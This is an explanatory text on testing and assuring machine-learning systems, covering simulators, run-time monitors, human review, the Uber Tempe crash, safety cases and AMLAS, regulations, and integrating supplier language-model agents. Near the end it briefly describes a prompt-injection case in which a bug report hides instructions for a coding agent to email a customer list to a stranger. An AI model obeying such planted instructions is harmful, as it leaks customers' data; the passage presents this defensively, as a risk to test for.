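The number of crashes a search finds is a poor guide to how often the car will crash, because the program looks for dangerous runs. Forty collisions in 500 runs, for example, do not mean a collision rate of 8 per cent. To estimate the rate, the team would have to know how common each situation is on the road. A search that finds no crashes doesn't prove the car is safe either. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that VerifAI, a toolkit for such searches, can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee that none exist.

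### The gap between simulation and reality

A crash in a simulator may result from flaws in the simulator rather than in the model. Its images may lack glare and dirt, its tyres may grip too well, and its pedestrians may walk too mechanically. Many CARLA tests also use traffic arranged by hand.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow the gap with *DriveE2E*, which recreates 15 real intersections in Beijing inside CARLA. They took 800 traffic scenes from 100 hours of video and reproduced the roads, buildings, weather and light. The cameras stood high above the road, so they recorded vehicles that other traffic would have hidden from a car's own cameras.

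The other road users in DriveE2E follow their recorded paths and do not react to the car under test. Yu and colleagues preferred this because existing models of reactive traffic can behave erratically at busy intersections. The recorded traffic is realistic as long as the tested car drives much as the original car did, and becomes less realistic the more the tested car departs from that. Waymo's simulator mixed recorded road users with simulated ones that could react, so its results also depended on how well the simulated ones imitated people.

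Engineers measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same test in both. They can photograph a street, recreate it in the simulator and compare what the detector finds in each set of images. They can also compare real and simulated braking distances on a wet track, or stage a whole scenario with a dummy pedestrian. Suppose the car stops 4 metres short of the dummy in the simulator and 3 metres short on the track. If the difference is about 1 metre in every test, the team can allow for it. If the simulator's error ranges from 3 metres too optimistic to 1 metre too pessimistic, no single correction will work, even though the average difference is still 1 metre.

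The accuracy a simulator needs depends on its use. A simulator that only has to show which of two planners is better can get every distance wrong, as long as it ranks the planners correctly. But if the team wants to know whether a car will stop before it reaches a child, an error of 1 metre may be too much. The gap between simulation and reality is hardest to measure where simulation is most valuable, because nobody can stage a high-speed collision among real people to check the result.

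### When there are no components to test separately

Several of these methods need a boundary between the model and the rest of the system. Building the error table and rerunning a crash with perfect detections both require a detector that reports positions or objects, and an end-to-end model reports neither. Engineers could instead tabulate its steering against the true situation. TaxiNet's position and heading had only 15 combinations, but a table for city driving would need a row for every relevant arrangement of road, traffic and signals.

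Separate components also reduce the retesting needed after a change. If a team replaces the brakes on a modular car, the detector's error table is still valid as long as the scenes are similar. If a team retrains an end-to-end model to brake more gently, the model's response to pedestrians may change too, so the team can no longer rely on the earlier tests.

Developers accept these losses because dividing a system into modules has drawbacks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that separate modules have clear objectives and failures that are relatively easy to interpret, but that information gets lost between them. For example, a detector may report a pedestrian's position but discard the turn of the head that suggests they are about to cross.

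Many newer end-to-end systems compromise by keeping separate parts but training them together. UniAD, for instance, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all trained to support planning. Engineers can score each part, but a correct detection does not prove that the planner used it. They can check this more directly by running the same simulated scene with and without a pedestrian. If the car brakes in exactly the same way both times, the pedestrian did not cause the braking.

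## Checking the safeguards and the people around the model

Because a learned model will sometimes be wrong, Carnegie Mellon University's chapter advises programmers to treat it as an unreliable function and design the rest of the system to handle its mistakes. The safeguards may be ordinary code, cheap hardware or people, and they can fail too.

Hulten's toaster, in which a model sets the toasting time, can have two safeguards besides the thermal fuse. Ordinary code can cap the time at, say, five minutes, whatever the model outputs, and a temperature sensor can switch off the heat above a threshold. The fuse is the last resort because it works without any software.

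An engineer can test these safeguards without a good model by replacing it with a line of code that always sets the toasting time to an hour, then checking that the toaster switches itself off. The result remains valid when the team retrains the model, because the test already uses the worst possible output. The engineer should also disable the safeguards one at a time, since a working time cap would hide a dead sensor. Another test is to freeze the program while the heat is on. If the cap runs on the same chip as the model, it will stop too, and only the sensor's own circuit or the fuse can prevent a fire.

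A toaster is easy to protect because overheating is easy to measure and switching it off is always safe and wastes at most a slice of bread. A car has no comparable measurement to show that it has failed to detect a pedestrian, and stopping suddenly on a motorway is itself dangerous.

### Monitors that stop the system too often

Engineers can add a run-time monitor, a program that checks for each input whether the model's output can be trusted. When the monitor rejects an output, the system switches to a fallback, such as slowing down or calling a person. Watching for gradual changes over months is a separate task.

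Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, judge a monitor by three figures, each a share of all inputs. The safety gain is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its output. The residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output. The availability cost is the share on which the model is right but the monitor rejects its output.

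Suppose a driverless shuttle passes 10,000 junctions, and its detector makes a dangerous error at 20 of them. A monitor catches 18 of the errors but also stops the shuttle needlessly at 499 of the other 9,980 junctions, or 5 per cent. Per junction, the safety gain is 0.0018, the residual hazard 0.0002 and the availability cost 0.05. On a route with 40 junctions, that means about two needless stops per trip. Only one alarm in 29 is real, so a remote operator who has to clear them may start pressing "continue" without looking, and override some of the 18 correct alarms. To reduce needless stops to an average of one every ten trips, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

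Salvi and colleagues found the same trade-off with real images. They built a monitor that uses the weather, road type, time of day and image quality to learn when an object detector is likely to miss something. It expresses what it has learned as "fuzzy" rules, which compare current conditions with typical examples. They compared their monitor with others trained on the same data, and counted a miss as hazardous if the missed object was a car stopped directly ahead. Based on the published proportions, there seem to have been 13 hazardous misses among roughly 2,300 to 2,600 images.

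| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images rejected needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 11 of 13 | 77% |
| Naive Bayes | 5 of 13 | 39% |
| Decision tree | 3 of 13 | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 of 13 | 3% |

Rejecting 77 per cent of images at random would catch about 10 of the 13 misses, so the neural network is hardly better than chance, and neither naive Bayes nor the decision tree beats it. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their fuzzy monitor improves safety more than the others while keeping the system available. For hazardous misses, only the claim about availability is true, because the fuzzy monitor caught none of the 13. They attribute the low safety gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, but these 13 misses remained after that exclusion.

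The fuzzy rules seem more useful before the car goes on the road. They sorted the training images into ten groups and marked two as unreliable. A typical image from one of those two is a dark, low-contrast picture of a city street on a clear night. Engineers can read such a rule and exclude those conditions from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work.

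The three figures also leave out what happens after a rejection. The formula for safety gain counts every rejected output as safe, even if the car then stops in front of a lorry. It also scores single images, but in this study's scenario the car crashes only after 14 misses in a row. A team therefore has to test the monitor together with the fallback over whole encounters.

### An image filter in eleven clinics

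Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease included a kind of run-time monitor that rejected photographs whose quality was too poor. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how this worked in practice by observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Before the system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the photographs to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. Beede and colleagues report that the results then usually took another week or two.

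The model could identify the disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes. According to MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images. The software also had to upload each image, and one clinic with a slow connection could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

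The filter may well have prevented wrong diagnoses, but it did so by sending people on journeys that some of them didn't need. The team reduced these unnecessary journeys without changing the model by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone made a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

In a larger study at nine Thai clinics, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), specialists reread every image after the model as a safeguard. Among 7,651 patients, the model found 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists found 84.8 per cent. Both had false-alarm rates of about 4.5 per cent.

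How much the specialists' reading helps therefore depends on how the clinic handles their disagreements with the model. Suppose the model and a specialist miss cases independently. If either can refer a patient, together they miss 0.086 × 0.152 of the cases, or about 1 per cent, but their false alarms rise to about 9 per cent. If the specialist has to confirm the model's finding, they detect only 0.914 × 0.848, or 78 per cent, which is worse than the model alone. A blurred photograph may mislead both, so the first rule probably misses more than 1 per cent of cases. The clinic would have to measure the actual rate, and trials of patient outcomes would be needed to show whether detecting more cases saves anyone's sight.

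### Whether people do better with a model

Many systems give the model's answer to a person who makes the final decision. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, a model alone and the two together. They expressed differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

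People with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the model, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the model was better, the combination did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and a model of the same accuracy:

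| Task | Model alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the model is wrong. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews, for example, will overrule the model when it is right. Showing people the model's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

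The experiments varied widely and date from before July 2023. Models have since overtaken people at many more tasks, which makes the discouraging half of the finding more relevant. The standard is also demanding. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, a hospital may reasonably care only whether the doctor does better with the model than without it.

The participants may also have had too little chance to learn when to trust the model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. A typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases without practice. When participants received both explanations and the right answers, the person and model together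 tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). When they received explanations but not the right answers, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. If the effect is real, it matters for jobs in which people seldom find out whether they were right, as when a nurse never hears what the specialist found.

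Newer studies also suggest that results depend on how people and models are combined. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots were about 95 per cent accurate on their own, but volunteers who consulted them did worse than volunteers who used a Google search. By contrast, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 2,100 written cases, pooling the diagnoses of doctors and models gave better results than either group alone. Pooling works because people and models tend to make different mistakes, as the three voting models did in the earlier example. A doctor who reads the model's answer before forming an opinion may adopt its mistakes.

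### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Prediction and response |
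|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path; no response |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path; no response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Stationary or driving along the next lane; no response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane; no response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it |
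| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; detects an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The sensors had registered her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

Correct and steady classification would probably have prevented the crash. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crossing, but only if it classified them as a pedestrian continuously. It also discarded an object's earlier positions each time the classification changed. Keeping them would have made a correct prediction possible even with a series of wrong labels, because the positions would have shown one object moving steadily towards the car's lane.

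Uber later changed the software to keep this history and to expect people to cross anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. So many things had changed that the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from better classification.

The car's software delayed emergency braking by a second, even when it classified a hazard correctly at once. It would have done so even if someone had stepped out from behind a van 1.2 seconds ahead of the car. Uber's engineers had added the delay because they feared that false detections would make the car brake violently, the same problem the shuttle had. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car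 would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would have done little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. An engineer who tested only whether the delay was gone would have missed this limit. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car with this limit that started braking at 1.2 seconds would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

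The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the others. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by the British centre Thatcham Research, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

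The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

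Uber had reason to doubt this safeguard before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. About five months before the crash, it also stopped sending a second person in each car, because a new tablet made it easier to record events. Each of these design decisions had a practical reason, but together they left one person responsible for preventing a collision.

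### Evidence that a person catches the errors

A test of the whole chain would have exposed this dependence. On a closed track, a team can send a dummy into the road and tell the operator to do nothing. It can then repeat the test with the operator responding and measure how long the complete response takes. Suppose the monitor needs half a second to raise an alarm and the operator needs another 2.5 seconds to look up and brake. At 20 metres a second, the car travels 60 metres before it begins to slow. The combined response might be too slow even if the monitor, the operator and the brakes each pass a separate test.

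When a person reviews a model's answers, the team needs to know how often the reviewer corrects wrong answers and how often they overturn right ones. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If the reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 errors but overturns 50 right answers, only 890 answers are right after review. A team that counts only the corrections could report that human review caught 40 errors without noticing that it made the results worse.

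The team can measure both rates by planting known errors among real cases, provided someone intercepts them before they affect anybody. Choosing how many to plant is hard. The NTSB cites research showing that people notice failures less reliably when automation seldom fails, so a reviewer who meets an error in every tenth case will probably be more alert than one who meets an error in every thousandth. But at one error per thousand, the team needs 100,000 cases to test the reviewer on 100 errors. A test with more frequent errors is still useful if the team treats the result as an optimistic estimate.

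The same problem affects tests of safety drivers. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies and required them to pass a driving test, which showed that they could react when they expected something to happen. The training could not establish whether the operator in Tempe would still be watching the road after completing the route 73 times with the software driving. A camera pointed at her could have shown whether she was, but Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

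## Arguing that the evidence is enough to deploy

After testing the model, the whole system, the safeguards and the people around them, a team may have hundreds of results, both good and bad, and most apply only to particular conditions. Someone has to decide whether they are enough to let the system operate. In safety engineering, the team usually writes that person a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Paterson and colleagues report that standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

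The decision-maker can approve the system, refuse it or approve it only for narrower conditions. The experimental taxiing aircraft, for example, was far more likely to stray from the line in the dark, so its engineers would have a better argument for approving it in daylight than at night. Narrower conditions make the argument easier to make, but they also make the system less useful. The team also needs evidence that nobody will use the system outside those conditions.

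### How a safety case is set out

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each claim branches into narrower claims until every branch ends in evidence. The table illustrates how the notation could apply to the system that warns pilots of No Entry signs. Its entries don't come from a real safety case.

| Element | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The system fails to warn the pilots at most once in 1,000 flight hours |
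| Strategy | How the claim is divided | Argue separately for the sign detector, the hardware and the cockpit indication |
| Solution | Evidence for a narrower claim | A log of 15,000 independent encounters in which the detector missed no sign |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim holds | Listed airports, daylight, at most 30 knots |
| Assumption | Something taken as true without evidence | The pilots also watch for the signs themselves |
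| Justification | Why a choice is acceptable | Guidance allows a minor failure this often |

The assumption in this example matters as much as the evidence, because it is the reason a failure to warn counts as minor. If the warnings are so reliable that pilots stop looking, a missed sign becomes more dangerous, and one failure in 1,000 hours may be too many. The log of 15,000 encounters would then no longer support deployment, even though it would still be correct.

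Engineers reuse arguments through patterns, which are GSN diagrams with blanks for details such as the names of the component and its environment. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that using one where the argument doesn't fit can be dangerous.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS provides a pattern for each of six stages in developing a learned component. The team fills in the patterns as it works and returns to earlier stages when a result requires it. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with their stop-sign detector.

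In the first stage, scoping, the team claims that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, and describes the component, the system and the environment in which the claim holds. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the engineers have identified the right requirements. For instance, a car on a motorway might stop abruptly for a sign that applies only to cars leaving at the next junction. If nobody has listed that hazard, every later stage can succeed and the car might still stop this way.

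In the requirements stage, the team claims that the scores it demands of the model correctly capture what the component has to do. The evidence is an expert review, or a simulation in which the detector exactly meets its requirements and testers observe what the car does. As the stop-sign example showed, a single average score can hide a broken requirement. The simulation can also mislead if the team scatters the permitted misses at random, because a real detector can miss the same sign several times in a row.

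The team claims that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to develop and test the model. The evidence includes a log of how the team collected the data and the results of checks on them. In the example, the car will drive in Britain, but the images come from Germany and from a different camera. Paterson and colleagues propose removing German signs that British roads don't have, but the data would still lack signs found in Britain and not in Germany. They also cite training in labelling partly hidden vehicles as evidence that labellers drew accurate boxes around partly hidden stop signs. This is probably a slip, but a reviewer has to catch such mismatches between claim and evidence.

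For the learning stage, the team logs its decisions and the reasons for them. The team claims that the model's type, parameters and development method are suitable, and that the model passes internal tests. The example team starts from a network trained for a self-driving truck, on the grounds that the scenes are similar. The roads may be similar, but a truck's camera is probably higher up. The team also has to choose among several models that pass, some of which miss fewer signs while others report fewer signs that aren't there. The better choice depends on how the car reacts to each error, which the people training the model may not know.

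Verification, the fifth stage, tests the model on data that the developers have never used. Testers deliberately include many difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk, so the score does not estimate how often the detector will fail on ordinary roads. They may also use mathematical proof. One tool, DeepCert, adds artificial fog to each test image and calculates how thick it can get before the model's answer could change. In an illustrative graph, the detector fails its requirement once the fog level exceeds 0.5. The team can argue that this is good enough if normal fog stays below 0.5, but 0.5 is a setting in a formula, so someone has to work out what visibility on the road it corresponds to. The proof also covers only the images tested.

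In the last stage, deployment, the team claims that the installed model still satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. The team lists its assumptions about hardware, software and inputs, tests the model on the target computer, and plans what to do if an assumption later fails. The example car uses a lightweight software library that stores the model's numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's own hardware. Passing these tests shows that installation has not degraded the detector, but not that the car will stop at a junction.

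AMLAS leaves tests of the whole system to other processes, including separate guidance from the same group at the University of York. A complete AMLAS argument therefore shows that a component does its part, provided the system's requirements were right. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose requirements were wrong. During deployment, users found that the model could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. Nobody had listed this hazard during design, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

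The method also covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Paterson and colleagues are mainly concerned with models such as image classifiers rather than generative ones such as large language models.

### Applying the method in medicine

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) extended AMLAS to a different kind of model, the AI Clinician. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a severe infection in which organs fail. It learned by reinforcement learning, which here meant finding the decisions in past hospital records that led to the highest total reward. The reward was positive if a patient survived 90 days and negative if not.

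The researchers first had to define an unsafe decision, although experts don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis. They chose four cases of giving far too little or far too much fluid or vasopressor. One was giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Another was giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

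They then counted these decisions at 984,269 points in the records. Clinicians had made 21,489 of them, and the original model would have made 20,079. The team retrained the model with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians made.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. In 15,630 of the 21,489 clinician decisions counted as unsafe, very low blood pressure was left almost untreated. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill than others, and suggest that doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. The records also include some dying patients whose doctors left their low pressure untreated. If many of these decisions were reasonable, a model that makes fewer of them isn't necessarily safer.

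Another problem is that 18,929 of these decisions remain. A penalty makes the model less likely to recommend an unsafe dose but doesn't prevent it, and the study set no maximum acceptable number. Ordinary code could ask the doctor to confirm the maximum dose of vasopressor whenever blood pressure is high. This would be better than a hard limit like the toaster's time cap, because some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure.

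Festor and colleagues call their work necessary but not sufficient. They did not carry out the data and deployment stages of AMLAS or measure what happened to patients who received the recommended doses. Their results could support one branch of a safety case, but not a decision to use the model on a ward. The study's main benefit was that it made the team define hazards that a survival score had left out and change the model as a result.

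*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which England's NHS Digital last edited in February 2023, advises manufacturers on using AMLAS for medical products. It tells them to analyse the hazards of the whole clinical pathway before they begin the first stage of AMLAS, and to involve clinicians because engineers alone are unlikely to find every hazard. It also warns that a model with a high overall score may still be unsafe, for example because it misses a rare form of a disease.

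Under the guidance, the manufacturer and the hospital also agree on who will integrate the model, monitor it and manage changes. Without this agreement, each may assume that the other is watching for faults. A manufacturer that proposes to do all three tasks without the hospital should have to produce clear evidence that it can.

### What the standards ask for

Some of the main standards and rules address the whole vehicle or aircraft and treat a model's test results as evidence. Others set out how to develop the model itself.

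| Document | What it asks for where model and system meet | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, road vehicles | Find and reduce hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as low sun confusing a detector | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and argue that data and tests support them | Published in 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full standard |
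| UL 4600, autonomous products | Write a safety case for the whole product, including learned parts, and have it independently assessed | Third edition published in 2023 |
| EASA's guidance and proposed rules, aviation | Show that the AI works within its declared conditions, and link the evidence to the aviation safety assessment | Guidance still developing; rules proposed in November 2025 but not final |
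| ARP6983/ED-324, aircraft equipment | Develop the learned part by a defined process tied to the system's requirements | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 185, automated driving | Submit a safety case for the whole driving system, supported by simulation, track and road tests | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 unless too many countries object |

None of these documents sets a score that every model must reach. The UN rules omit one deliberately. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Automated cars differ too much for one test to suit them all, and a manufacturer could tune its software to pass a fixed list of tests.

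This flexibility leaves the assessors with a lot to judge. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation No. 185 as requiring a safety case to show "reasonable coverage" of foreseeable conditions. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing this requirement. The quoted passages leave the manufacturer to explain its method, measures and targets. One company might count fog as covered after testing three densities at one speed, and another only after ten densities at five speeds. The authority has to decide whether each standard is reasonable. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the draft of a parallel global rule, the authority may also demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

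Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. Regulation No. 185 is still legally a draft, because the parties to the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations have six months from 30 July to object. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object, and it will not apply in a country that has objected.

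Aviation regulators have gone further in separating the model from the system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for a description of the conditions in which the system operates and a separate operational design domain for the learned part. The two need not match, so an aircraft may fly at night even if its camera model works only by day, as long as another part of the system takes over after dark. With both descriptions, a reviewer can find any conditions that neither the model nor another part covers.

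EASA (2026) also says that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. Uber would have had trouble showing that its human operator's role in Tempe was realistic.

The aviation documents are behind schedule. Comments on EASA's proposed rules closed in March 2026, but as of September the agency had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Slides from SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publishing ARP6983/ED-324, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December, with a supporting report due in mid-2027. Aircraft manufacturers seeking approval for a learned component today therefore have to agree on much of the evidence with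 the regulator case by case.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has objected that people who are asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. The team making the argument usually wants to deploy, has spent years on the product and chooses which tests to describe. It can write a convincing argument without lying if it never looks for the conditions in which the system fails.

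The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. A careful study of how the aircraft could catch fire might have exposed the danger.

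Independent review is the usual remedy, and UL 4600 requires it. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. Formal independence is not enough if the reviewer lacks the time, the raw data or the authority to stop the project. A reviewer who sees only the finished argument can check whether its conclusions follow, but not whether the team left out its worst test results.

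Another remedy is to include doubts in the argument itself. For each claim, someone records what could make it false, and the team has to answer with evidence, narrow the claim or mark the doubt as unresolved. A reviewer of the airport system might object that the 15,000 test encounters included no faded signs. The team could then test the system on faded signs, or restrict it to airports that repaint theirs regularly. This answers Leveson's objection better than reviewing a finished document does, because it gives someone the job of finding faults. It works less well if the team writes its own doubts, since people tend to think of objections they can already answer.

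Some researchers propose assigning each claim a confidence level and using these to calculate confidence in the conclusion. The result depends heavily on how the doubts are related. Suppose a safety case rests on ten claims and the team is 95 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If all ten doubts come from a single cause, such as test data from the wrong country, the probability is 95 per cent. Graydon and Holloway, who reviewed such methods at NASA in 2017, showed that they can give implausible results and recommended further validation before use. Confidence levels can still help a team find its weakest claim, but a calculated confidence of 97 per cent in the conclusion is not a good reason to deploy.

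### Whether safety cases improve safety

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Even if accidents have fallen since then, safety cases may not be the reason, because the industry also got a new regulator and better equipment. The spread of safety cases to other industries shows that regulators find them useful, but that is weaker evidence than a lower accident rate would be.

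There is even less evidence for learned components. On its *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy promises assurance that a system "will perform safely and as expected". Paterson and colleagues, who developed the method, are more cautious. They report some evidence that teams can apply it in various fields, and are using case studies to find out whether it is practical and produces a clear safety case. A clear safety case is easier to check, but the system it describes may be no safer. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, acknowledges that its own objectives for autonomous systems have much stronger support in theory than in practice, and does not yet consider them proven through use.

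The case studies show that writing a safety case can uncover problems. The wildfire team learned that its model failed over urban areas, and the sepsis team found unsafe recommendations and reduced them. Neither study shows whether engineers would have found the same problems without a safety case. For example, a careful tester might have tried the wildfire model on images of cities anyway.

An experiment could test whether safety cases help reviewers find flaws. Researchers could plant known flaws in the evidence for a system, give half the reviewers a safety case and the other half the same evidence as ordinary reports, and count the flaws each half finds. This would not show whether safety cases also change how engineers design a system. To learn that, researchers would have to compare whole projects that use safety cases with ones that don't.

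## When the component is a general-purpose model made by someone else

Under AMLAS, a team logs how it collected its training data and why it chose its type of model. A company that pays to use a large language model over the internet has no such logs, because the model was finished before the company got access to it. Such a company is an integrator, meaning an organisation that builds another company's general-purpose model into its own system.

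Suppose a company that sells billing software wants an agent to fix the bugs its customers report. An agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop, where each result affects what it does next. The wildfire engineers could derive the required detection rate from the fire service's needs and then train their model to reach it. The agent's supplier built its model for many uses, so it never had a requirement from the billing company. The company still has to work out how good the agent must be, but if the model falls short, the company can usually only change the system around it or choose another model.

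The model can also give different answers to the same input, because a language model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. The same bug report can lead to a good fix one time and a bad one the next, whereas Pai's sign detector always gave the same answer for the same image. The supplier may also replace the model, and the company's old test results would then describe a component it no longer uses.

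### Who tests what

The supplier has to run the tests that need its training data or its unreleased models, such as checking whether public test questions were in the training data. It also makes sense for the supplier to run tests that would give the same result for every customer, such as whether the model will help someone write a computer virus.

The integrator has to test whatever depends on its own instructions, code, tools and staff. A supplier can report that its model writes good Python, but not whether the agent will follow the billing company's rule that nobody may alter a sent invoice. As with the toaster, the company can test its safeguards without the model, by running a script that tries to alter a sent invoice using the agent's password.

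Some risks need tests from both the supplier and the integrator. For example, a bug report might contain hidden instructions for the agent to email the customer list to a stranger. The supplier can measure how often its model follows such instructions in general, and the integrator can check whether the agent can send email. An agreement on responsibilities, like the one NHS Digital recommends for hospitals and manufacturers, would also help.

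### A test set drawn from the real task

The billing company could collect 200 bug reports that its engineers have already dealt with, restore the code to its state before each fix, and give the agent each report as the customer wrote it. The company should use some of the reports to improve the agent's instructions and keep the rest for the final test.

SWE-bench Verified applies the same idea to public code, with 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A program applies the model's change, then runs two sets of tests, one to check that the bug is gone and one to check that everything else still works. The benchmark came out in August 2024 and became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

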